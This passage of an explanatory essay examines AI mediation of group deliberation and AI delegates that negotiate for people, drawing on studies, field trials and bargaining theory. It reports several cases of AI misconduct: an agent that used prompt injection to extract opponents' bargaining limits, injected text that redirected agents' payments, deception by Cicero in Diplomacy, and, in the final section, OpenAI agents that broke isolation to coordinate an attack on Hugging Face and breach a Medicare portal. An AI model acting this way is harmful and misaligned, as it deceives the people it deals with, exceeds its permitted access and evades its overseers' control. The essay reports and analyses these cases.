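| Eve | Keep | Local first | Lower, reworded | Lower |

If only first choices counted, "Keep" would win with two votes, although three of the five people like it least, and the two versions of "Lower" would split their supporters. In the pairwise comparisons, "Local first" wins because it beats every other statement by three to two. Ana, Ben and Cara prefer it to "Keep", and Cara, Dev and Eve prefer it to each version of "Lower". It would still win if the model had written ten more versions of "Lower", which matters because a language model that writes 16 drafts will often repeat itself.

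Sometimes no statement beats all the others. Suppose seven people vote on statements P, Q and R. Three rank them P, Q, R, two rank them Q, R, P, and two rank them R, P, Q. Then P beats Q by five to two, Q beats R by five to two, and R beats P by four to three. The Schulze method resolves this cycle by comparing chains of victories, scoring each chain by the winner's votes in its weakest victory. The chain from P through Q to R scores five, while R's direct victory over P scores only four, so P ranks above R. P also ranks above Q, so it wins.

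### The 2024 experiments

The study involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each group at random to mediate. The mediators received instructions on writing group statements and a bonus for each statement their group liked best. Participants preferred the AI statement to the mediator's 56 per cent of the time.

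The AI statements had a real but small lead. They were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105 for the human-written ones, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside judges found the AI statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in how fairly they summed up the opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

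The comparison leaves out revision, which may be the most useful part of the process. Participants never criticised the human mediators' statements, so the mediators had no chance to revise them. In other groups, which used only the AI, people preferred the revised statement to the first draft in 64 to 68 per cent of cases. In a further experiment, revisions that took account of the criticisms did better than ones that ignored them, so people did not prefer the revised statement just because it came later. Revising the draft thus seems to have helped more than having an AI write the first one, and human mediators might have gained as much from revising theirs. The mediators were also amateurs, and a professional can ask questions, correct a factual mistake or keep the discussion on the subject, none of which the Habermas Machine does.

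The researchers then measured whether groups became less divided. They subtracted the percentage of members on one side of a question from the percentage on the other, so a group split three to two scores 20 and a group split four to one scores 60. The average score rose by about eight points after the AI-mediated rounds, the same rise as if one person in one of every five groups had moved from a minority of two to the majority and nobody else had changed sides. In the first set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23 to 39 per cent.

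Agreement did not rise in 75 groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions, so something in the mediation itself seems to help. The mediator need not be an AI, since human mediators raised agreement by about as much, according to the LessWrong post. Tessler and colleagues put more weight on speed and scale than on better mediation, because the AI writes a statement in seconds and a person needs several minutes.

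### Minority views and the virtual assembly

A system that seeks the widest endorsement could simply write down what the majority thinks. To check for this, the researchers used software to place each text on a scale between "agree" and "disagree", then calculated how much weight the minority's opinions had in determining where the group statement fell. Minorities made up 29 per cent of the average divided group. Their opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the first drafts, which rose to 36 per cent in the revisions, probably because dissenters had more to criticise.

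Dissenters got more than their share of the text, but opinions moved, on balance, towards the majority. The majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of the divided rounds, and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent. The measure of that share is also crude, because a statement can fall in the middle of a scale without containing the argument that a dissenter cared about.

The last experiment was a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to match the UK population by age, ethnicity, region and other traits. They met online for three one-hour sessions in April and May 2023 and discussed nine questions, without the expert testimony that such assemblies usually hear. Agreement rose by about as much as in the earlier experiments. On five of the questions, there was some evidence that opinion shifted in the same direction across the separate groups. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers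 to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent, and support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60 to 75 per cent. Nobody seemed to change their mind about Brexit.

Even the assembly of 200 consisted of small groups, and no one has shown that the system can write one good statement for 1,000 people. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), an essay by Tessler and several colleagues, considers how it might. One possibility is to divide 1,000 residents into 100 groups of ten, find common ground in each, then combine the statements ten at a time until one is left. Residents could inspect the result at every level. But a statement meant to please 1,000 people may end up with very little substance.

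Participants' time is another limit. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI has made the mediator faster but has not reduced the work for participants, who must still read, write and come back as the discussion moves on. Drafting takes only seconds of a 15-minute round, so speeding it up further would save almost nothing, just as instant detection saved the hypothetical health agency little. *Habermolt* proposes letting AI representatives deliberate for people, which would save them time but remove the part in which they consider what others think.

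### Live discussion and disputes

DeepMind researchers have since had a less encouraging result. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments from November 2025 in which groups of three divided real donations among charities after five minutes of live text chat. In the larger experiment, with 675 people, each group held one discussion without a facilitator and two with different styles of AI facilitator. The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement.

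The method was different, so this is not a failed replication. The participants talked directly to each other, and nobody drafted a statement for them to criticise. The AI also had little room to help, because the median group already scored 91 out of 100 for agreement after the first discussion. Still, many committees work more like these direct discussions than like a series of private submissions.

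The participants preferred having the facilitator anyway. Many said it made sure everyone was heard, but in the transcripts people took part just as unequally as before. Anyone who judged the tool by user satisfaction would have concluded that it worked.

Results from disputes are somewhat better. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) compared an AI mediator with novice human mediators and with no mediator. The AI reduced negative emotion significantly more than the humans. It also suggested more trade-offs, in which each side gives up something it cares less about, but the evidence that this led to better deals was only marginally significant. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) tested an AI system that prepares people for mediation. It raised their trust and confidence about as much as human mediators did, and its guesses about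 what they wanted had 36 per cent smaller errors. As in the 2024 study, AI was roughly as good as the people it was compared with, and sometimes a little better, which could make it valuable where the alternative is no mediator.

### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes the most demanding field trial, which involved more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders from civil society groups and ran from April to July 2024, during a war. The method was related to the Habermas Machine but not the same. Participants wrote short statements in Hebrew, Arabic or English and voted on each other's. Software picked out the statements with support on every side, a language model condensed them, and native speakers checked the wording. The participants then voted on the result, and no AI was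 involved in the count.

The researchers calculated agreement with each statement separately among Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. They used the lowest of the three figures as the statement's score, so a large group could not outvote a small one. All ten published statements scored at least 84 per cent. The five addressed to world leaders scored at least 90, and every side's top choice among them was the call for an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages.

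Summarising politically sensitive talks can take months because every phrase has to satisfy all sides. The model did this kind of summarising in a few hours, which made it practical to hold four rounds of dialogue in four months. However, the participants worked in peacebuilding, so they were much easier to bring together than their governments or the wider public. There was also no comparison group that tried to agree without AI.

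Konya and colleagues also warn that people agree most easily on vague statements, and their own results show hints of this. A call to recognise both peoples' right of self-determination got at least 96 per cent agreement on every side. A demand to end the occupation and the expansion of settlements, which would require more of one government in particular, got 84 per cent, the lowest of the ten. Ranking the statements by agreement alone would have put this demand last, but participants ranked it second in importance among the five statements addressed to residents of the region.

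The joint letter asked for things that only governments and armed groups could deliver, and neither had taken part. The peacebuilders could use the letter to campaign but could not order a ceasefire.

### vTaiwan and the use of agreement in government

Taiwan tried to connect such a process to government a decade earlier. Volunteer programmers set up vTaiwan in 2014 and 2015 at a minister's invitation, after student protesters had occupied the parliament. It used a program called Polis, in which people submit short statements and vote on each other's but cannot reply, which prevents arguments in comment threads. The program groups people who vote alike and shows which statements have support in every group. Unlike the Habermas Machine, which writes new text to create agreement, Polis maps agreement that already exists.

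The best-known case was about Uber, whose drivers had no taxi licences. In 2015 the voters on Polis divided into supporters and opponents of the company, but both camps wanted passengers to be insured and drivers to be properly licensed. Officials then questioned Uber and the taxi industry at a public meeting. The voters' agreement helped to shape the rules that the government adopted in 2016 for taxis booked through an app, but Uber followed them only after the government raised the fines for unlicensed transport. It suspended its service in February 2017 and returned two months later in partnership with licensed car-rental firms.

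By 2018 vTaiwan's organisers had counted 26 issues and said that more than 80 per cent of them, or about 21, had led to government action. That would be a far better record than most public consultations have. The figure needs some discounting because it comes from the organisers and "action" can mean much less than a new law. Issues also usually went forward only if a ministry was willing to take part, which excluded many questions on which the government did not want advice. Most cases concerned the digital economy, where few voters had fixed loyalties.

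The government never had to accept vTaiwan's results, and vTaiwan handled far fewer issues after 2018, although the software worked as well as before. The process did best when an official who could change the rules had promised, before the voting started, to listen. The Habermas Machine's assembly had no such official, so there is no comparable rate for how often its statements became policy.

### Endorsing a statement and keeping a promise

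Critics have questioned whether endorsement is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's objection that Habermas himself never said deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus. On this view, deliberation is valuable because people give each other reasons as equals, which participants who send private notes to a machine don't do. They may all approve the same paragraph without knowing why the others think as they do. Palomo Hernández, of Italy's Scuola Normale Superiore, adds that the training data, the goal and the voting rule each build in a view of what deliberation is for. A developer who aimed for the clearest statement of a disagreement, for example, would have built a different machine.

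Tessler and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that a group statement need not express a single opinion, and that people may endorse it because they think it describes their differences fairly. The 2026 essay defines common ground as what participants accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. On this view, "we agree on X but not on Y" is a success, because it gives the next meeting an agenda. The developers also accept that caucus mediation gives people no chance to build relationships, and they intend the statements as proposals to discuss, not binding decisions.

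This is a good answer to the worry about false consensus, but the evidence for mutual understanding is weaker. Participants said their view had moved closer to the group's about 30 per cent of the time, which shows that the process influenced them but not that they could explain an opponent's reasons.

People who endorse a statement also haven't promised to act on it. In the earlier game between two rivals, both could sincerely endorse "we should both show restraint", and each would still do better by racing. The participants in the 2024 study gave up nothing by approving a text on immigration or the minimum wage. If a real budget or border had depended on the wording, some would have had a reason to misstate their opinions. The Schulze method makes it harder to gain by ranking statements dishonestly, but it doesn't check whether the opinions people typed in were honest. Someone who noticed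 that revisions give extra weight to dissenters could exaggerate his dissent.

A drafting tool therefore helps most where people are willing to act together but do not know how much they agree, as with passenger insurance in Taiwan. It helps less where each side already knows what the other wants but doubts that it will keep its word, because the main obstacle is then distrust, which a better statement does not remove.

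### The risk of a mediator that steers

A mediator that can move a group towards agreement might also move it towards a particular answer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) measured how strong that influence could be. Christopher Summerfield, a co-author, also worked on the Habermas Machine. In four experiments with 6,923 people, AI systems competed with human persuaders, including world champion debaters. The debaters had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

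In the first experiment, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more. The debaters still fell short after coaching with the help of the AI that had beaten them. They matched it only when the researchers made it write short messages at human speed, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people could barely tell which persuaders were making things up. In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about a non-political topic, a conversation with the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser by about 7 pence.

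When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after their conversations with the AI, its influence on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. But even a temporary influence could matter when a committee votes at the end of a meeting, because the decision can last much longer than the opinions behind it.

Because these systems were instructed to persuade rather than to mediate fairly, the results show more about what a dishonest operator could attempt than about what an honest mediator does. Tessler and colleagues looked for accidental steering in their virtual assembly and found no sign that groups moved further towards one side when the AI's statements leaned that way. But they tested only the overall slant of the text, so they would have missed the effect of a moderate statement that happened to contain one very persuasive argument.

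Parisi and colleagues found that AI facilitators steered groups even when nobody had instructed them to favour anything. One style of facilitator reduced the share of money going to the Global Fund for Women by 5.5 percentage points, and the other by 3.8. This likely happened because the AI often repeated an unusual proposal from one member when it summed up the discussion, which made that proposal look like a natural starting point. Participants in the same conditions also reported more trust in the process.

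That trust may rest on a mistake. Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argue in a 2025 letter to *Science*, summarised in MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, that people may think an AI mediator is objective because they misunderstand its designers' choices, such as how it ranks statements. A final vote offers only limited protection, since people the mediator has already swayed will vote for its text in good faith.

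Researchers could detect the steering in the charity experiment only because other groups had discussed the same charities without AI. A real committee that meets once has no such comparison. An institution that planned to rely on AI mediation could create one by having several groups discuss the same question, giving some of them a mediator from a different developer or no mediator, and checking whether they all reach the same conclusions.

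## AI delegates that negotiate

Negotiating parties, unlike the people who endorsed the Habermas Machine's statements, have to give something up, and each has a reason to hide how much it would concede. Some researchers hope that AI delegates bargaining on people's behalf could make deals easy enough to reach that many long-running conflicts would be settled.

Companies already offer simple delegates. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) lists several, including Pine AI, which phones companies to dispute a customer's bills, and Google's "Ask for Me", which calls small businesses about prices. According to the paper, developers mostly train and test AI agents to help whoever is talking to them. But a delegate has to protect its principal, the party it represents, from the party it is talking to.

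### From a briefing to a deal

Suppose a factory wants to discharge waste water into a river where other people fish. Under Forethought's design for automated negotiation, they would reach a deal roughly as follows:

1. Each side briefs its delegate, which reads the relevant documents and asks about anything unclear. The fishers might say that they could tolerate some discharge in winter, when they fish less, but would rather the factory did not know this.
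2. The delegates exchange offers through a neutral mediator that keeps each side's secrets. A third party that both sides trust could run it. For high stakes, the mediator might need published code and cryptographic protection.
3. The mediator looks for a package that both sides would accept, such as discharge only in winter, plus a payment.
4. Each delegate returns with the proposal and explains what it would have cost to get more. If something important comes up that the briefing did not cover, it asks its principal first.
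5. The principals approve the deal, reject it or send the delegates back.

The last step protects people from obvious blunders, but a principal who sees only the final proposal cannot easily tell whether a better delegate would have got more. Approval also takes human time, which becomes the bottleneck if a company has thousands of small deals.

### Cheaper bargaining and the Coase theorem

The economist Ronald Coase provided the main argument for expecting large benefits from easy negotiation. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), he argued that people can often settle a dispute over harm by agreement, whichever side the law favors.

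Suppose the discharge saves the factory 400 a month and costs each of 50 fishers 10, or 500 in total. If the law protects the fishers, the factory would have to pay them at least 500 for permission, so it keeps the river clean. If the law allows the discharge, the fishers can pay the factory 450 to stop, or 9 each, and both sides are better off. The river ends up clean in both cases, and the law determines only who bears the cost. Economists call this result the Coase theorem.

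This holds only if bargaining costs little, as Coase stressed. In the second case, a deal creates a gain of 100. If reaching it costs each fisher 5 in time and fees, the total cost is 250 and no deal is made. If delegates cut the cost to 0.50 each, the total is 25 and the deal is worth making. Séb Krier's essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI delegates, which could let people bargain over many harms that they now leave to regulators or put up with.

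Some early evidence comes from Walmart, which tried a chatbot because it had far more suppliers than its staff could negotiate with. In *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (2022), Van Hoek and colleagues report that the chatbot reached deals with 64 per cent of the 89 suppliers in a pilot and saved 1.5 per cent on the spending involved. Most of those suppliers would otherwise have had standard terms without negotiation. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) cautions that a delegate's systematic errors spread across as many contracts as its gains do.

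The Coasean argument also depends on three legal conditions. Somebody must have a defined right to discharge waste or to be free of it, because otherwise nobody knows who has to pay whom. Courts must enforce the contract, or the factory could take the money and keep discharging waste. The people affected must be identifiable so their delegates can take part.

Destructive technology often fails all three. A laboratory that works with dangerous viruses puts billions of people at risk, and no law settles what it owes them. If a virus escaped and killed millions, the laboratory could not pay for the damage, so a promise of compensation would be worth little. A terrorist will not sign a contract. Paying people to refrain from something dangerous can also tempt others to threaten it, and easier negotiation would help extortionists find victims and companies fix prices.

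Making bargaining easier doesn't remove free riding either. Each of the 50 fishers would prefer the other 49 to pay. A delegate that serves its principal well might refuse to contribute in case the deal goes ahead anyway. A contract that takes effect only if all 50 sign would solve this, but it would let any one fisher hold out for better terms.

### The MIT negotiation competition

The largest test of AI bargaining took place in February 2025. Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology invited people around the world to write instructions for a negotiating agent, then ran more than 180,000 negotiations between the agents. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes the results. The agents bargained over the sale of a chair, a rental contract and the terms of a job, according to Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*.

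Agents told to be warm and friendly reached more deals, which is the main reason they did better than the ruthless agents many entrants had expected to do best. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but they created less total value for the two sides, and Walsh reports that aggressive agents were more likely to end in deadlock. The entrants chose their own instructions, so warm agents may have done better partly because more skilled entrants chose warmth.

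The first version of the paper, which covered about 120,000 negotiations, describes two outstanding agents. The overall winner had instructions to work through its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities before making an offer. It reached a deal in 81 per cent of its negotiations, and ranked in the 99th percentile for the value it created and the 93rd for the share it took. Its opponents also rated the experience highly, but they were AI agents, and their satisfaction would matter little to the people they represented.

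The agent that claimed the most value cheated through prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages that made opposing agents reveal their bargaining positions. It then pressed for terms close to the limits they revealed. Its author worked for a company that sells AI negotiation to large corporations.

This weakness undermines the first step of the proposed mechanism. A delegate bargains well only if its principal briefs it truthfully, and a truthful briefing contains exactly what the other side most wants to know. A neutral mediator protects that information only if nobody can trick the delegate into revealing it.

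### Magentic Marketplace

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents can also find the right partner among many, a step that two parties who already know each other can skip. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, built a simulated market in which each customer's agent looked for a business, asked it questions and placed an order. In the larger version, 100 customers faced 300 restaurants or contractors. An order counted as a success only if it included every dish or service the customer wanted and the business had the right amenities, such as parking. The agent's score was the value of a successful order minus the price.

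When the software gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible total. They did worse when they had to search for matches themselves, though the leading models still beat a simple rule of buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right menu.

When the researchers raised the number of search results from 3 to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few of the businesses listed. Depending on the model, they accepted the first proposal they received in 60 to 100 per cent of cases, and they almost never accepted the third. A business could therefore gain more by answering quickly than by offering a better price.

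Bansal and colleagues think their market's design may partly explain the result. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may compare offers more thoroughly. But the hope that delegates will make bargaining easier depends on their considering many more possible deals than people can, and these agents did not yet benefit from having more options.

The researchers also let some businesses lie about themselves. Fake awards, invented reviews and prompt injection had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. With GPT-4o and two small open models, prompt injection often redirected every payment to the dishonest business.

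### Real goods and weaker agents

The best field trials so far used real people and their belongings. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees for less than ten minutes each about what they would buy and sell, and at what prices. Each person then got a Claude agent with a $100 budget in an online marketplace. The agents advertised, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and people met to hand over the goods. Participants rated the deals at about 4 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, and 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service.

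Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market that did not count. In two of them, a coin toss decided whether a person's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model, or on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic could then directly test what happens when one side has a better delegate.

| Difference between the models | Result |
|---|---|
| Deals per person | Opus users made about 2 more |
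| Selling the same item | Opus got $2.68 more |
| Buying the same item | Opus paid $2.45 less |
| Perceived fairness (4 is fair) | 4.05 for Opus, 4.06 for Haiku |

The average item sold for about $20, so the weaker model cost its owner roughly 12 or 13 per cent of the price on each deal. People did not notice this loss. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one version and Opus in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference once Anthropic had accounted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices.

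Asking owners to approve the deals would not have corrected this, since they thought the deals were fair. It would have caught some other mistakes. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had, and another falsely said it was moving into a new flat.

The participants were volunteers from the company that makes the models, and traded with colleagues. An agent that shops on behalf of the public would deal with people who have more to gain from deceiving it.

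Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured more directly how well agents understood the people they represented. Employees in six offices each offered a book to trade and chatted with Claude for about five minutes about their reading. Each person also ranked ten books, and the agent tried to predict the ranking. It put 61 per cent of the pairs in the right order, or about 27 of 45, compared with 22 or 23 for guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat. It concluded that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mostly because they lacked information about the people they represented. As in the earlier trial, the choice of model made more difference than the instructions.

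A longer interview would presumably help with books. A delegate is harder to brief on a dispute when the principal has not decided what it wants, or when parts of an organisation want different things.

### Reluctance to hand over control

Even a good delegate helps only people who let it act. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, had 243 people play bargaining games in groups of three. Each player held coloured chips and privately knew what each colour was worth to them. On each of nine turns, one player proposed a swap and the other two accepted or declined. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of AI help: an advisor that suggested moves, a coach that commented on the player's own ideas, and a delegate that played the turn itself. All three used the same model, and players could always ignore the help.

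People most often chose the advisor as their favourite (44 per cent) and least often chose the delegate (19 per cent). Yet groups earned significantly more in total only when they had access to the delegate. The advisor's proposals were just as good, but players changed or ignored them and went back to the sort of trades people make without help.

Players who did not use a delegate also gained 21.6 per cent when others in their group used one. This looks like the opposite of Project Deal, where stronger agents did well at the expense of weaker ones. The difference probably lies in what they were bargaining over. The chips were worth different amounts to different players, so a well-chosen swap could make everyone richer. But once two people have agreed to trade a bicycle, any extra money for the seller comes from the buyer.

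*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews experiments in which people bargained more fairly through a programmed agent than in person. But in one study, most participants said afterwards that they would rather have played the game themselves, perhaps because delegation had left some of them with much smaller gains than others.

Zhu and colleagues suggest giving people a short time to veto what a delegate has done, instead of asking them to approve every move. This resembles the approval step in Forethought's design, and it would keep human edits from spoiling good proposals. It would suit a chip game better than a treaty, where a parliament may want to change a clause.

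### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Delegates may become more loyal, harder to trick and better at finding partners, but even perfect delegates would miss some worthwhile trades. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade when a buyer and a seller each know only their own value for an item and neither can be sure that the buyer's is higher. The proof assumes that nobody can check the values, that both sides can walk away, and that no outsider adds money.

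In the standard case, the buyer's value *v* and the seller's value *c* are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A trade creates a gain of *g* = *v* − *c*. Larger gaps are rarer, and the density of a gap of size *g* is 1 − *g*. If everyone knew both values and traded whenever *g* was positive, the average gain would be

∫₀¹ *g*(1 − *g*) d*g* = 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

Now suppose that the mediator has to ask each side for its value. It can ensure that neither gains by lying if it sets each side's price independently of that side's own report. The buyer pays *c*, the lowest value he could have reported and still got the item. The seller receives *v*, the highest she could have reported and still sold it. The mediator therefore loses the whole gain from every trade, or 1/6 on average. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other payment rule could achieve the same result at a smaller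 loss.

A mediator without a subsidy must therefore block some good trades. Suppose it allows a trade only if the gap is at least *t*. By the same logic, the buyer pays *c* + *t* and the seller receives *v* − *t*. The mediator loses *g* − 2*t* on each trade, which is a profit when the gap is small and a loss when it is large. Over all possible pairs the two cancel out when

∫ₜ¹ (*g* − 2*t*)(1 − *g*) d*g* = 0,

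and the solution is *t* = 1/4. The average gain is then

∫ *g*(1 − *g*) d*g* from 1/4 to 1 = 9/64,

or about 84 per cent of 1/6. Trade takes place 28 per cent of the time, although it would be worthwhile half the time. The lost deals are the ones with the smallest gains, which is why losing 44 per cent of them costs only 16 per cent of the value.

The house from the earlier example, worth 60 to the seller and 80 to the buyer, falls into this gap if values can lie anywhere between 0 and 100. Suppose both name a price in secret and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. Each does best by shading their price, so the buyer offers less than the house is worth to them and the seller asks for more. In the best-known equilibrium, the buyer offers about 62, the seller asks for 65, and they don't trade.

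A more capable mediator cannot avoid this, because the theorem covers every possible procedure, regardless of the number of rounds or the computing power available. Any negotiation could be replaced by a machine that collects both sides' true values and then bargains for each side as well as possible. The result would be the same as if they had bargained themselves, so the limits on honest reporting also apply to negotiation. A loyal AI delegate does almost the same job as that machine. If the mediator could read the delegate's briefing, the principal would have a reason to lie in it.

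Sixteen per cent is not a large loss, and people often lose more than the theorem makes unavoidable because they miss possible trades or run out of time. AI could still recover much of that extra loss. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* uses a theoretical benchmark of this kind to judge agents that have private information and bargain over supply contracts. The comparison can show whether an agent created value, gave it to the other side, or destroyed it by delaying or by accepting a deal worse than no deal.

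The loss also shrinks under other assumptions. In a market with many buyers and sellers, each has little influence on the price and so little reason to bluff. Two parties can also limit bluffing if they have many separate issues to settle. A mediator can let each side call only a tenth of the issues vital, so that neither can claim they all are. AI delegates might make it practical to bargain over a hundred issues at once. The parties could also commit to a procedure before they learn what a deal is worth to them, when neither yet knows whether honesty will hurt it.

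### Proving a private value

The most direct remedy is to make the private information checkable. If the seller's accounts prove that she would accept 60 and the buyer's order book proves that the house is worth 80 to him, the mediator can announce a price of 70. Because neither side can bluff about these values, no worthwhile trade fails.

In principle, proof from one side is enough for every worthwhile trade to go ahead. If the seller proves that the lowest price she would accept is 60, the mediator can set the price just above that and let the buyer decide. But the buyer then takes nearly all the gain, so a seller is unlikely to volunteer the proof. Disclosure is easier to arrange when both sides have to do it together, and a confidential AI auditor could let them do it without showing each other their files.

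Documents can't verify every claim. A factory's accounts show its costs, but no record proves how much a government cares about an island or how many casualties it would accept to keep it. An auditor could collect speeches, budgets and minutes, but a government that expected the audit could write them to support its claims.

### War as a failure of bargaining

Unlike house buyers, states have no court above them, and a dissatisfied state can go to war. These differences matter more than the size of the stakes. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states ever fight, since war destroys things the two sides could have divided.

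Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 1. State A would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would cost A and B *a* and *b* respectively. A can expect *p* − *a* from fighting, and B can expect 1 − *p* − *b*. Any peaceful division that gives A a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* is better for both than war. With *p* at 0.6 and costs of 0.1 each, that means any share between 0.5 and 0.7.

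One explanation for war is private information. Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 1, and each expects to lose the equivalent of 0.1 by fighting. If A thinks it would win with probability 0.7, it demands at least 0.6. If B thinks A's chance is only 0.4, it offers at most 0.5, and no division satisfies both. Each could correct the other's mistake by revealing its strength, but each also has a reason to exaggerate, so their claims are hard to believe. Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan that began in 1904. Russian leaders were confident of winning, while the Japanese military privately put its chances at about even. Japan could not have proved its strength without giving away plans that depended on surprise.

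AI might ease this kind of dispute. A trusted mediator could compare both sides' secret estimates and tell them only that they could not both be right. Forecasting systems might also give both governments the same independent estimate of how a war would go. The Myerson–Satterthwaite loss would be smaller in such a case, because two estimates of the same war should converge as the evidence improves. Governments would still worry that the mediator might leak their secrets.

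Fearon's other main explanation is that one side cannot trust the other's promise because power is about to shift. Suppose the territory yields an income of 1 in each of two years, and whoever wins a war in the first year keeps all the income. A rising state would win with probability 0.3 in the first year and 0.9 in the second, once it has a new weapon. A war costs each side 0.1.

| | Rising state | Declining state |
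|---|---|---|
| War this year | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Peaceful split of 0.3 and 0.7 in both years | 0.6 | 1.4 |

Both would prefer the peaceful split. But next year the rising state could expect 0.8 from a war, so it would no longer settle for 0.3. The declining state knows it will get at most 0.2 then. Even if it received the whole income this year, its total would be 1.2, less than the 1.3 it can expect from attacking now. So it attacks, although neither side has any secrets.

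Historians see something like a commitment problem in 1914, when German generals wanted a war before Russia finished rearming, which they expected by 1917. AI delegates would not have helped much. They could have found within seconds a settlement that both sides preferred to war, but Russia could not bind its future government to it.

An agreement about the source of the shift in power could help. If the rising state gave up the new weapon and the other side could check this quickly, the rising state's chance of winning would stay at 0.3 and it would have no reason to break the deal. This would be an arms control problem, in which the speed of detection matters more than the quality of the bargaining. Rapid technical progress makes the problem harder because it allows larger shifts in power within the time that an agreement is meant to last.

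Most real disputes are of more than one type. A government that fears a rival's rise may be wrong about how fast the rival is rising, and better information could calm it. Delegates would also need to know whom they represent, because a foreign ministry, an army and a parliament may want different things from the same talks. The five-minute chat that left agents unsure about people's taste in books would be a poor way to learn what each of them wants.

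### AI in diplomacy

The diplomatic uses of AI that governments and international bodies have made public mostly help people prepare for negotiations they conduct themselves. For example, in 2018 IBM showed trade negotiators a system that searched existing agreements for rules on where a product counts as made. In June 2020 the UN's envoy for Yemen used AI software to consult more than 500 Yemenis online about a ceasefire and the future of the peace process.

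The nearest thing to a test of an AI delegate between states is the board game *Diplomacy*. Seven players each control a European power before the First World War. They make promises in private, then write their moves in secret, and are free to break their promises. In 2022 Meta's AI system Cicero played 40 online games against people. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top tenth of players who played more than one game.

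Cicero could thus persuade people to cooperate without a court to enforce deals. Meta had tried to make it honest, but Peter Park and colleagues, in *AI deception* (2024), found games in which it promised to support a player and then helped attack him. Breaking promises is part of Diplomacy. Only one player can win outright, so a delegate trained to win has no reason to seek a settlement in which all seven powers survive.

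## The 2026 attempts to slow frontier AI development

On 11 July 2026 about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. After this and other incidents, the leaders of several AI companies called for slower AI development. Companies paused some of their work, let outside evaluators into their offices and signed an accord at the White House. The United States and China agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents.

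AI companies have a commitment problem much like the one between a rising and a declining state. All of them might prefer to slow down together, but none can be sure the others would keep their word.

### The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the Hugging Face attack from OpenAI's records. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. More than 50 agents had joined in within hours of the first message, and within three days about 700 were attacking Hugging Face.

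Another OpenAI agent had already breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI learned of the breach in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September.

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| First message between agents to the attack on Hugging Face | Under 3 days |
| Attack to OpenAI's finding that its agents were probably responsible (20 July) | 9 days |
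| Attack to the outside investigators' report (26 August) | 46 days |
| Medicare breach to OpenAI's report to the government | 84 days |

The comparison is a little unfair to the people involved, because an investigation has to be accurate and the agents only had to keep trying. But OpenAI took at least 44 days to learn of the Medicare breach, then another 10 to 40 days to tell the government. Better monitoring software could shorten the first delay. The second depended on people deciding whom to tell and when, and a company may have legal or commercial reasons to put that off.

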